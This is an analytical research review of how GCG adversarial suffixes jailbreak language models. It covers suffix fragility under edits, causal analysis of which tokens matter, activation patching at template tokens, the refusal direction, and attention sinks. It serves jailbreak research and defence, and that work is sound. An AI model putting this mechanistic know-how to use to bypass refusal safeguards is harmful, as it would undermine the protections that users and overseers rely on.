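Researchers knew that GCG suffixes were fragile well before Mask-GCG. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) changed random characters in finished suffixes and measured how often the attacks still worked. Without any changes, the ASR was 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters brought it below 1%. (In the text, they attribute this result to inserting characters and to overwriting a continuous patch, but in the graph's caption they attribute it to changing scattered characters.) Their defence, also called SmoothLLM, uses this fragility by taking a vote over several altered copies of a prompt.

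Small character edits can break a suffix even when some of its tokens are unnecessary, partly because the edits alter many tokens at once. The suffixes for Llama 2 averaged 95 characters. If such a suffix has 20 tokens, each is about five characters long. Changing a random 10% of characters leaves a five-character token intact with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the edit alters about eight of the 20 tokens. The tokeniser may also split the altered text differently.

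If a 20-token suffix has two spare tokens, and changing any of the other 18 ends the jailbreak, then changing one random token leaves the jailbreak working only 10% of the time. Changing two random tokens leaves it working only if they are the two spare ones, which has a probability of 1 in 190. Random edits therefore nearly always break the jailbreak, even though an experimenter who chooses which tokens to delete can remove both spare ones without breaking it.

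A suffix with six spare tokens would still survive one random change only 30% of the time and two changes about 8% of the time, close to the limits set by Cherepanova and Zou's results. This model is too simple, since the spare tokens might not all be removable together, but it shows that random edits can break nearly every suffix even when almost a third of the tokens are spare.

A more recent experiment measured the decline in greater detail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, altered different numbers of characters in GCG suffixes and found that the ASR falls roughly exponentially and levels off above zero. For $k$ scattered changes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

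$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which gives about 15% after two changes and 2% after ten. For a continuous patch of ten characters, their fit gives about 10%, far above the figure of under 1% that Robey and colleagues give in their text for patches of about that length. The fits are also doubtful for very small edits. With no changes at all, the two curves should agree, but one gives 31% and the other 21%.

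Kumarappan and Mehrotra think the curve has this shape because suffixes often depend on a small subset of critical characters. If each change has an independent probability $p$ of hitting one, the attack's chance of surviving $k$ changes declines exponentially, as $(1-p)^k$. But their fitted rate gives $p = 1-e^{-0.376}$, or 31%, which suggests the subset isn't very small. The same curve would arise if every character mattered a little and any change had a 31% chance of ending the jailbreak. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the same characters repeatedly and see whether the same ones always broke the attack.

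The ASR that remains after many changes isn't strong evidence of redundancy either. Robey and colleagues noticed that models often answer a heavily altered prompt by saying it contains unrelated words and symbols, and that several judges count this as a jailbreak. Some of the remaining successes may be such replies.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra found a slower decline and a higher floor for PAIR, whose prompts are readable text. Pratap and colleagues' audit similarly found that altering characters was an unreliable defence against fluent jailbreaks. Natural text also seems to have far more spare tokens than optimised text. When Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned Wikipedia passages in the same way as their optimised prompts, they could remove an average of 61% of the tokens without changing Pythia-6.9B's continuation.

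## What token tests can and cannot reveal about causal structure

A suffix that fails after almost any random edit can still contain tokens it doesn't need, so different tests can give opposite impressions of the same jailbreak. An example where we know how the tokens combine makes it easier to see what each test measures.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request but complies when three extra tokens, A, B and C, follow it. Several rules would fit this behaviour. An AND rule requires all three tokens for the jailbreak to work, an OR rule requires at least one, and a majority rule requires at least two. For simplicity, assume that each combination either always works or always fails.

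| Test | AND | OR | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each token | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient for each token, all three present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete one token | Fails | Works | Works |
| Add one token to the bare request | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Prune one token at a time | Keeps all three | Keeps one | Keeps two |

An experimenter could tell the three rules apart by both deleting single tokens from the suffix and adding single tokens to the bare request. But under the majority rule, both tests are negative for every token, as they would be for a token that does nothing. In a 20-token suffix, the same happens under any rule of the form "at least $k$ tokens" with $k$ from 2 to 19, so these tests can't distinguish a jailbreak that needs any two of its tokens from one that needs any nineteen.

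Token Highlighter, Zhao and colleagues' single-token replacements, and Mask-GCG all start from a full prompt and weaken or remove tokens. None of them adds single tokens to a refused request, the test that distinguishes an OR structure from a majority structure.

### Why the Shapley values are all equal

Djema and colleagues ranked tokens by Shapley value before deleting them. To calculate these values in the example, we add the tokens to the bare request one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and credit the token that makes the jailbreak work. This is always the last token added under AND, the first under OR, and the second under majority. Each token takes each position in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6 = 1/3 under every rule.

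The tie follows from two of the axioms in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019). Symmetry gives interchangeable tokens equal values. Efficiency makes the values add up to the full prompt's result minus the bare request's result, here 1 − 0. Any rule that satisfies both axioms must therefore give each of the three tokens 1/3.

The gradient row of the table uses the multilinear extension, which turns the yes-or-no rule into a smooth function. If A, B and C are independently present with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, it gives the probability that the jailbreak works:

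$$f_{\text{AND}} = abc, \qquad f_{\text{OR}} = 1-(1-a)(1-b)(1-c), \qquad f_{\text{maj}} = ab+ac+bc-2abc.$$

The derivatives with respect to $a$ are $bc$, $(1-b)(1-c)$ and $b+c-2bc$, which equal 1, 0 and 0 when every token is certain to be present. Each function is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed, so this derivative equals the effect of deleting the token. Token Highlighter's influence score is based on a derivative with respect to an embedding in a real model, so it needn't be exactly zero for a redundant token. But Hu and colleagues also calculate it with the full prompt in place, where other tokens may compensate for the one they are scoring.

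Shapley values average over many such backgrounds. If every token is present with the same probability $t$, the derivative is the expected effect of adding one token to a random selection of the others, as *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The Shapley value is the integral of this derivative from $t=0$ to $t=1$:

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \int_0^1 (1-t)^2\,dt = \int_0^1 2t(1-t)\,dt = \frac13.$$

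The three curves differ before integration. A token matters most under AND when the others are all present, under OR when they are all absent, and under majority when about half are present. An experimenter could estimate the curve by deleting tokens at random, at several rates, and measuring each token's effect at each rate. This would give more information than the Shapley value, but it wouldn't show which tokens work together. For example, with four tokens, the rules "A and B, or C and D" and "A and C, or B and D" both give every token the curve $t-t^3$.

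Interaction scores try to fill this gap by comparing what two tokens do together with what they do separately. If $v(T)$ is 1 when the set of tokens $T$ produces a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, the interaction of A and B against a background $T$ is

$$v(T \cup \{A,B\}) - v(T \cup \{A\}) - v(T \cup \{B\}) + v(T).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over backgrounds and comes to +1/2 for each pair under AND, −1/2 under OR and 0 under majority. The zero is misleading because both A and B are needed when C is absent (+1) and either is enough when C is present (−1), and the two effects cancel. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the same zero for "at least $k$ of $n$" rules in general, although it doesn't hold for the two extremes, AND and OR. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed an alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, that avoids the zero. But when it scores single tokens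 and pairs, it gives each token 0 and each pair 1/3 under both AND and majority.

### Minimal sufficient and minimal blocking sets

We can list the combinations of tokens that matter instead of scoring each token. A minimal sufficient set makes the jailbreak work without the other tokens, but no part of the set does so alone. Removing a minimal blocking set stops the jailbreak, but removing only part of it doesn't.

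| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| AND | {A, B, C} | {A}, {B}, {C} |
| OR | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A, B, C} |
| Majority | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

A set of tokens is sufficient if the jailbreak works with those tokens alone. If adding a token never stops a working jailbreak, then removing a set of tokens blocks the jailbreak exactly when that set includes at least one token from every sufficient set. A complete list of either the sufficient sets or the blocking sets therefore determines which combinations of tokens work, and so determines the other list.

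A single minimal sufficient set is much less informative than the full list. Suppose pruning a suffix of three tokens, A, B and C, leaves A and B. This fits the majority rule, where any two tokens are enough, but it also fits "A and B", where C has no effect, and "A and B, or C alone". Under this last rule, the result depends on the order of pruning. Deleting C first leaves A and B, while deleting A and then B leaves only C. The suffix compression ratio would be 33% in the first case and 67% in the second, for the same suffix. Pruning repeatedly in random orders would uncover some of the alternatives, but there could be too many to list. If any 10 tokens out of 20 are enough, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets.

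Finding one minimal blocking set leaves the same kind of uncertainty. If removing A and B together stops the jailbreak but removing either alone doesn't, the jailbreak might need any two of A, B and C, at least one of A and B whether or not C is present, or C together with at least one of A and B.

The claim that a few tokens are responsible for a jailbreak can mean either that those tokens are sufficient for it or that removing them blocks it. If a jailbreak needs all 20 tokens of its suffix, its smallest blocking set has one member and its smallest sufficient set has 20. In general, if a jailbreak needs at least $k$ of $n$ interchangeable tokens, the minimal sufficient sets have $k$ members and the minimal blocking sets have $n-k+1$. Taken at face value, Djema and colleagues' two-token deletions show that most of their prompts had blocking sets of one or two tokens, but every one of those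 prompts could still have needed its whole suffix.

Real prompts may also violate the assumption that extra tokens never weaken a jailbreak, since some tokens may push a model towards refusal. Suppose a jailbreak works with token A alone and with A, B and C together, but fails with any two of them. Greedy pruning would keep all three, because removing any one stops the jailbreak, and would never discover that A is sufficient. Djema and colleagues' results hint at this problem, because the rate of harmful replies didn't always fall when they deleted more tokens.

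### Which tokens count as causes

Under the OR rule, the jailbreak has more causes than it needs, like the doorbell with two parallel wires. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Courts often use a but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. No token passes this test under OR, even though the tokens made the model comply.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that applies the but-for test under certain contingencies. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates it with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started. The fire depends on the lightning in the contingency where the arsonist doesn't drop the match, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same reasoning. This definition makes each of the three tokens a cause under AND, OR and majority, so it can't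 be used to tell the rules apart.

Halpern (2015) tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* by allowing other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match are separate causes of the forest fire only if the fire needed both. If either would have been enough, the cause is the two together, and each is only part of it. *What caused what?* (2017) notes that causes under this definition correspond to the minimal sets of variables that would have to change for the outcome to change. In the token example, these are the minimal blocking sets, so the causes are single tokens under AND, pairs under majority and all three tokens together under OR.

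Halpern also defined a degree of responsibility, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates for the same fire. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number held fixed as a contingency. The lightning and the match each get 1/2 when either would have been enough. With three tokens, each gets 1 under AND, 1/2 under majority and 1/3 under OR, so responsibility distinguishes these rules, which Shapley values can't. But no single number per token can describe every structure. With four tokens, each one's responsibility is 1/2 under both "A and B, or C and D" and "at least three of the four".

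Halpern writes that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful, and he doesn't claim to have proved that his is the right one. For jailbreaks, the greater difficulty is that all these definitions require knowing the rule, which the experimenter is trying to find. A 20-token suffix has 1,048,576 subsets, and each would need several trials because replies vary.

### Patching in both directions

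Researchers face the same problem when they study a model's internal components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions for copying activations between runs. For a jailbreak, noising would copy activations from a refused run into a compliant one, to test whether the activations they replace were necessary for compliance. Denoising would copy activations from the compliant run into the refused one, to test whether they are sufficient for compliance.

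They use a circuit in which two components feed a third to show why the direction matters. If the third needs both inputs (AND), noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either input is enough (OR), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. An experimenter who used only noising would miss both inputs of an OR circuit, just as single-token deletion misses all three tokens under the OR rule.

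Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn this into a method for classifying the connections inside a model. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. Connections that both find belong to what they call ADDER gates, where contributions add up. They also analyze three kinds of search that usually rely on noising, and conclude that gradient estimates find no part of an OR gate, while greedy search and learned masks find only some of it. Greedy search removes the alternatives in an OR gate until only one is left, and keeps that one because it has become indispensable.

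These searches resemble Token Highlighter's gradients, greedy pruning of a finished prompt and Mask-GCG's learned weights, so the analysis probably carries over to tokens. But Chen and colleagues assume that each gate connects directly to the output. The majority rule breaks this assumption because it is an OR of three ANDs ("A and B, or A and C, or B and C"). Under this rule, neither noising nor denoising one token at a time finds anything, so combinations still need to be tested even when both methods are used.

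Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that experiments on one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks more often add up. If causes add up, each has a measurable effect of its own.

Addition could produce all three rules in the token example. Suppose each token adds 1 to an internal score, and the model complies when the score reaches a threshold. A threshold of 3 gives the AND rule, 2 gives majority and 1 gives OR. Deleting a token always lowers the score by 1, so an experimenter who could measure the score would detect every token under every rule, while one who recorded only whether the jailbreak worked would detect them only under AND. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measurements for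 exploratory work partly because a yes-or-no measure can hide important contributors or give all the credit to whichever one pushes the model over the threshold. The threshold might also vary between requests, so the same suffix could follow an AND rule on a request the model strongly resists and an OR rule on a milder one.

Backup components cause a related problem. In some models, when an experimenter disables an attention head, another head that normally contributes little takes over its function. Mueller compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle, where the second rock would have broken it if the first had missed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A continuous measure would still show the missing 30%, but a jailbreak judge might record no change.

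### Tokens and mediators

In the example with the internal score, every rule works through one mediator, the score, but the same token rules could equally work through two. The table gives four possibilities. M, M₁ and M₂ are internal signals, and any active signal is enough to make the model comply.

| Token rule | One mediator | Two redundant mediators |
|---|---|---|
| AND | A, B and C together activate M | A, B and C together activate both M₁ and M₂ |
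| OR | Any one token activates M | Any one token activates both M₁ and M₂ |

Moving across a row changes the number of pathways but not the model's reply to any combination of tokens, so even testing every subset of the suffix cannot distinguish one mediator from two. An experimenter would have to block M₁ and see whether the jailbreak still worked. Many interchangeable tokens can feed one mediator, and a single indispensable token can feed several, so neither redundant nor indispensable tokens show how many pathways there are.

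A token rule can still suggest where to look for mediators. If a jailbreak works when it contains tokens A and B, or tokens C and D, it is reasonable to guess that each pair has its own mediator, though both pairs might activate the same one.

Showing that a token activates a signal, and that the jailbreak needs the signal, doesn't prove that the jailbreak needs the token. Mueller explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A jailbreak could work the same way. Suppose a token makes the model more likely to refuse but also activates a signal that overrides refusal. Blocking the signal would make the jailbreak fail, but deleting the token would remove both effects and might leave the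 jailbreak working.

Including the mediators can change which tokens count as causes. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both together. If "the match alone" is held at its actual value, false, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a cause under the modified definition. Similarly, a token that isn't a cause of the model's compliance may be a cause of its complying through M₁.

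Whether a jailbreak has a bottleneck also depends on how large a piece of the model counts as one mediator. Mueller suggests that the whole residual stream after a layer could count as a bottleneck, because everything the model has computed so far passes through it. But this would be true of any behaviour, so it explains little about jailbreaks. Bottlenecks at single neurons or attention heads would be more informative, but Mueller sees no reason to expect them. Denoising has a similar weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component late in the network can restore a behaviour by itself because its activation already contains the results of earlier steps. Finding that such a component is sufficient therefore doesn't show that only one route led to it.

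### Redundant pathways and variation between prompts

Researchers usually measure interventions across many jailbreaks, which introduces another ambiguity. Suppose that 100 jailbreaks all work, and that blocking two signals, M₁ and M₂, together stops every one of them. Here are three ways this could come about, with the share of jailbreaks that still work after each intervention:

| How the jailbreaks work | Block M₁ | Block M₂ | Block both |
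|---|---|---|---|
| 50 use only M₁, 50 use only M₂ | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All 100 can use either | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50 use only M₁, 50 can use either | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The first row shows variation between prompts, and the second shows redundancy within each jailbreak. If an experimenter blocked only M₁ and half the jailbreaks survived, they could not tell whether the survivors never used M₁ or had M₂ as an alternative. To distinguish these cases, they would need to test the same prompts with M₁ blocked, with M₂ blocked, and with both blocked.

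Averages can also hide what happens to individual prompts. If 50% of attempts still succeed when M₁ is blocked, half the jailbreaks may always fail, or every jailbreak may fail half the time because the model samples its replies. Repeating each prompt would distinguish these cases. Zhao and colleagues' average effects for tokens are ambiguous in the same way, since an average of 0.5 could come from a token that is always necessary in half the prompts or one that is necessary half the time in every prompt.

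*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* argues that different attack strategies may strengthen or suppress different internal concepts, and that one strategy may work for requests about violence but not for requests about cyberattacks. Its method therefore explains one jailbreak at a time. But different explanations for two jailbreaks don't by themselves show that the jailbreaks use different mediators. Both might have the same two redundant pathways, and the search might find one in the first prompt and the other in the second.

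Blocking one signal still stops some attacks if different attacks rely on different signals. But if either of two signals is enough for every attack to succeed, blocking only one stops none of them, so a defender who tests the blocks one at a time might discard both, even though they would work together.

### What each family of token methods leaves undetermined

Besides the number of mediators, each family of methods leaves open different questions about the tokens themselves.

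Ranking tokens by gradient doesn't reveal whether a low-scoring token has no effect or has a substitute elsewhere in the prompt. It also doesn't show whether a high-scoring token works alone or depends on other tokens. Recalculating the gradients after removing the top-ranked tokens would help identify substitutes, since a substitute's score should rise once the token it duplicates is removed.

Shrinking, deleting or replacing a group of tokens gives different information depending on the outcome. If deletion stops the jailbreak, and the failure isn't a side effect of damaging the prompt, the deleted group contains a blocking set. The test doesn't show how much of the group was necessary or whether the group would work by itself. If the jailbreak survives deletion, the remaining tokens are sufficient, but the deleted ones may have been sufficient too. Survival after shrinking shows less,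 because the weakened tokens are still in the prompt.

Pruning a finished suffix finds one sufficient set and puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. The discarded tokens may have been useless, or they may have formed a second sufficient set. An experimenter could check by testing whether the jailbreak works with only the discarded tokens. If it does, the suffix contained at least two separate sufficient sets. If it doesn't, the discarded tokens could still be partial substitutes that work only in combination with some of the kept tokens, as they are under the majority rule. Mask-GCG's results don't allow this check because it prunes tokens before the search has finished.

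## Evidence for a bottleneck at the template tokens

To count a jailbreak's mediators, researchers have to intervene inside the model. The template tokens are a natural place to start because they lie between the suffix and the reply, and the model predicts its first reply token at the last of them. In a study published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes work through these positions. Their results are probably the most direct evidence for a bottleneck, although part of what they found follows from the transformer architecture.

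### Blocking and copying the suffix's influence

The study covers about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The suffixes came from 300 GCG runs, because the collection includes strings from intermediate steps of each search. They varied greatly in universality, Ben-Tov and colleagues' term for how many unseen harmful requests a suffix works on.

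The main experiment used 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the template positions from attending to the suffix in every layer and attention head. The suffix stayed in the prompt and the reply tokens could still attend to it, but nearly all the jailbreaks failed.

They then replaced the activations at the template positions in 300 failed attempts with activations from successful jailbreaks, and most of the attempts succeeded. The first experiment tests whether the signal from suffix to template is necessary, and the second tests whether the template activations are sufficient. If both results held without qualification, the template tokens would be a bottleneck.

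### What the architecture guarantees

The blocking result is not very surprising, because the model has to predict its first reply token from a vector that contains no information about the suffix's tokens. In the first layer, the template positions can attend to the request and to each other but not to the suffix, so their outputs don't depend on it. The request's positions don't depend on it either, because they come earlier. In every later layer, the template positions therefore still read only from vectors that the suffix hasn't affected.

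The suffix still occupies positions, so the template tokens are further from the request than they would be without it. Apart from that gap, the prediction is the one the model would make for the bare request, which it refuses. (This assumes the usual way of blocking attention, in which the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one.)

The same would happen with any text in the suffix's place. If a user ends a question with "Answer in French" and an experimenter blocks that instruction from the template tokens, the reply will start as if the user hadn't written it. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that a reply that opens with a refusal usually stays a refusal. So we should expect nearly all the jailbreaks to fail under this block, however many mechanisms the suffix uses.

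From the second token of the reply onwards, the model predicts from positions that can attend to the suffix directly, so a suffix could in principle make the model comply even after the reply has started as a refusal. To test this, an experimenter has to choose how the reply starts.

### Starting the reply by hand

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran two controls, one in which the reply opens with dummy text and one in which it opens with an affirmative phrase. Either opening gives the suffix a route to the next token that avoids the template positions.

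With the template route still blocked, most suffixes failed more than 60% of the time even when the reply already began with an affirmative opening that offered help. The architecture doesn't force this result, because the model could still read the suffix while writing the rest of the reply. This makes it much better evidence for the importance of the template tokens than the result of the original block.

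A plausible explanation is that the template positions influence more than the first word of the reply. Later reply tokens also attend to them, so template activations that the model computed without the suffix may keep signaling refusal after the reply has begun. The model would then write "Sure, here is" and go on to refuse.

The attempts that still succeeded are harder to interpret. For most suffixes they made up less than 40% of the total, which could still be a substantial share. If the suffix caused these successes, it also had a direct pathway from its own tokens to the reply, and the template tokens aren't a strict bottleneck for the whole answer. But the supplied opening may have caused them instead, since Qi and colleagues' models often completed harmful answers after a long enough opening, without any suffix.

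Running the same requests with the same opening and no suffix would help decide between these explanations. Suppose the success rate is 35% when the opening is present and the reply tokens can also attend to the suffix. If the opening alone also succeeds 35% of the time, the direct route contributes little or nothing. If the opening alone succeeds only 5% of the time, the direct route accounts for most of the difference, although it still depends on help from the opening.

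The failure rate for each suffix is also an average over many requests, so it can't show whether every request had an alternative route or only some did.

### What the copied activations contain

Part of the patching result may also follow from the architecture. If an experimenter copies the final-layer activation at the last template position from one run into another, both runs must have the same probabilities for the first token of the reply. The reply to a successful jailbreak usually begins with an affirmative phrase, so a reply patched from one will probably begin that way too.

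The later tokens aren't fixed in this way. They can attend to the failed attempt's own request and suffix, which remain in the prompt, and the model could return to refusing. Since most of the 300 attempts succeeded, the copied activations usually led to more than an agreeable first word. But the opening itself could have contributed to this success. Giving the model only the first few words of a successful reply, without the copied activations, would show how much the activations add.

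The template positions may add a lot, but they come late in the processing of the prompt, after the model has already combined information from the request and the suffix. Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about late components therefore applies here. Several earlier processes may have produced the activations that the experimenter copies in one step.

### One cut through 20,800 connections

The experiment cut every connection from the suffix to the template tokens at once, so it can't show whether the jailbreak depends on one of those connections or many. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with eight attention heads each, and its chat format puts five template tokens between the user's message and the reply. A 20-token suffix therefore has 20 × 5 × 26 × 8 = 20,800 connections to them.

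Whether this counts as one mechanism depends on how large a unit we allow. Everything the template tokens receive from the suffix can count as one mediator, and by construction the suffix can affect the first reply token only through it. But Mueller's objection to treating the whole residual stream as a bottleneck applies here too, because any text at the end of a message, harmful or not, influences the first reply token through these same connections.

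The more interesting claim is that a few heads, or one signal, cause most of the effect, which could be tested by blocking less at a time. If blocking a particular ten heads stopped most jailbreaks and blocking almost any other ten had little effect, that would be good evidence for a compact mechanism. An experimenter would also have to block groups of heads in combination, because any one of several groups could be enough, as with tokens under an OR rule.

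### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues also have a finer measure, the dominance score. It measures how much of what attention adds at a template position comes from the suffix. In any layer, attention's output at position $i$ is a sum with one term for each token $j$ that the position can attend to:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \leq i} c_{j \to i}.$$

The term $c_{j \to i}$ adds up the contributions of token $j$ through all the heads. Within one head, the contribution is the attention weight on token $j$ multiplied by a vector that the head computes from that token. Let $a_{S \to i}$ be the sum of the terms for the suffix tokens. Up to normalisation, the dominance score is the dot product of this part with the whole:

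$$D_S(i) \propto a_{S \to i} \cdot a_i.$$

The score is high when the suffix's contribution is long and points in the same direction as the total. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (−1, −1), for a total of (3, 0). Their dot products with the total are 12 and −3, and dividing these by the total's squared length, 9, gives shares of 1.33 for the suffix and −0.33 for the rest. The suffix's share exceeds 1 because the rest of the prompt's contribution points away from the total. Attention weights alone couldn't show this, since they measure how strongly a head attends to a token but not what the head takes from that token.

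GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance scores, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. More universal suffixes tended to score higher. At layer 20 of Gemma's 26 layers, the correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55, so dominance statistically accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55²).

The 1,200 suffixes also aren't independent, because several can come from one run. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.51 to 0.59 if we count every suffix separately. It widens to 0.47 to 0.62 if we count only the 300 runs, but is still well above zero.

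The intermediate strings may create a more serious problem. A suffix could become both more universal and more dominant as its search progresses, so part of the correlation may reflect how far each search had got. Any other property that changes steadily during a search could correlate with universality in the same way. Comparing only final suffixes would avoid most of this problem.

### Weakening the strongest contributions

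Intervening on the contributions gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does. Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, hijacking suppression, multiplies the top 1% of contributions to the template positions by 0.1. The ASR fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models, with only a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

The 60% reflects how the researchers sampled their test set and doesn't estimate how often GCG works. The share of successful jailbreaks that survived the defence is more informative, and it was 15%, 27% and 40% if the defence didn't turn any failed attempts into successes.

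This is more useful than the full block for determining whether there is one mechanism or several. If all contributions were equal, reducing 1% of them by 90% would remove only 0.9% of the total. If weakening a random 1% has much less effect than the defence, the defence's large effect suggests that most of these jailbreaks depend on a few strong contributions.

But a small share can still contain many routes, since 1% of the 20,800 connections is 208. The strongest contributions also vary between prompts, so two jailbreaks could fail under the same defence because they lost different connections. The jailbreaks that still worked might have used weaker connections that the defence did not change, or a tenth of the original signal might have been enough.

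### The refusal direction

Many heads could also contribute to the same internal signal. In that case the bottleneck would be the signal itself, and it wouldn't matter much which heads produced it. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They calculated it as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts:

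$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

Here $H$ is a set of harmful instructions, $B$ is a set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a given layer and position.

Arditi and colleagues removed the component along this direction, $r$, from the activations at every layer and position. Chat models then answered many of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, that they would otherwise have refused. When the researchers added $r$ instead, the models refused harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

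They also used it to explain how suffixes work, although they examined only one optimised suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. When random tokens followed a harmful request, the value along the refusal direction stayed high at the last token of the prompt. The optimised suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The heads that normally contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results suggest a similar process for a much larger collection of suffixes.

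However, a bottleneck for refusal needn't be a bottleneck for jailbreaks. If refusal requires this direction, suppressing it is one way to get an answer. A suffix could also leave the direction alone and change how later layers respond to it. Simply adding the direction back during a jailbreak wouldn't settle the matter, because adding enough of it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. It would therefore stop the jailbreak however the suffix worked. A fairer test would restore the direction only to its level for the same request without the suffix. (LOCA, a method that searches for small internal changes that restore refusal, comes closer to this.)

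Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks could make other, semantically dissimilar classes less effective. They suggest that the classes may share a mechanism, and found that effective jailbreaks make a prompt appear less harmful in the model's internal representation. But the vector could also work across classes because it makes the model more likely to refuse in general.

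Later work supports the direction's role in refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped refusal directions between models with different architectures, including Mamba, which doesn't use attention. On the Mamba-to-Mistral pair, removing the mapped direction gave an ASR of 60.0%, compared with 27.0% for a random direction. Most of the successful replies were coherent, so the higher rate wasn't just the result of the judge scoring nonsense as success. However, this experiment concerns how models refuse and provides little evidence about how a suffix prevents refusal.

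Researchers often measure the refusal direction at the same positions Ben-Tov and colleagues studied. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama 3.1's usual chat format, the fifth from last is the marker that closes the user's turn. In Zhao and colleagues' replacement test on GCG prompts, the corresponding marker in Llama 2 had one of the largest average effects. Replacing it may have disturbed a position that carries the model's refusal signal, though the test can't confirm this.

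There is also evidence that suffixes do more than lower this one signal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the change that a suffix makes to an activation into two parts. If $\Delta$ is the change and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, then

$$\text{push} = -\Delta \cdot \hat r, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \lVert \Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r \rVert.$$

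For instance, if $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta = (-3, 4)$, the push away from refusal is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4. Both quantities correlated strongly with whether a suffix transferred to prompts or models it wasn't optimised for. If suffixes worked only by pushing activations away from refusal, the orthogonal shift shouldn't matter. But it might correlate with success only because stronger suffixes cause larger changes overall, and testing this would require varying one quantity while holding the other fixed. Refusal may also involve more than one direction, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found when it compared categories of refusal.

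### Attention sinks

Attention sinks may explain why suffixes so strongly influence later positions. A sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention even when its meaning is unimportant. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that sinks at the first token occur across models that predict text one token at a time, including small ones. Punctuation and template tokens can also become sinks.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to create attention sinks. Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%. If that reduction is relative, it would lower an attack success rate of 50% to 8%. The typical effect may be considerably smaller, since 84% is the largest reduction observed.

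They trace the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens cause small changes along that direction, which accumulate from layer to layer until the residual stream is much less aligned with refusal. This suggests a possible link between the findings about attention and the refusal direction, in which later positions attend heavily to the suffix and the information they receive from it reduces the refusal signal. But if the reduction builds up across layers, the jailbreak may not depend on any single layer or head. The refusal direction could be a bottleneck even though many components help suppress it.

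Sinks might also explain why Cherepanova and Zou's optimised prompts rarely worked after all their punctuation was removed, even though Mask-GCG gave individual punctuation marks low weights. If several marks can serve as sinks, removing one may not matter because another takes its place. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A strong attention sink in the suffix also takes attention away from the request. *Attention Slipping* found that models attend less and less to the harmful request as a GCG search progresses. Masking the suffix removes the suffix's own contribution, but it also returns attention to the request. Suppose a head at the last template token gives 60% of its attention to the suffix, 30% to the request and 10% to everything else. Masking the suffix raises the request's share to 75%. The jailbreak may then fail because the suffix no longer counteracts refusal, or because the model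 again attends enough to the harmful request.

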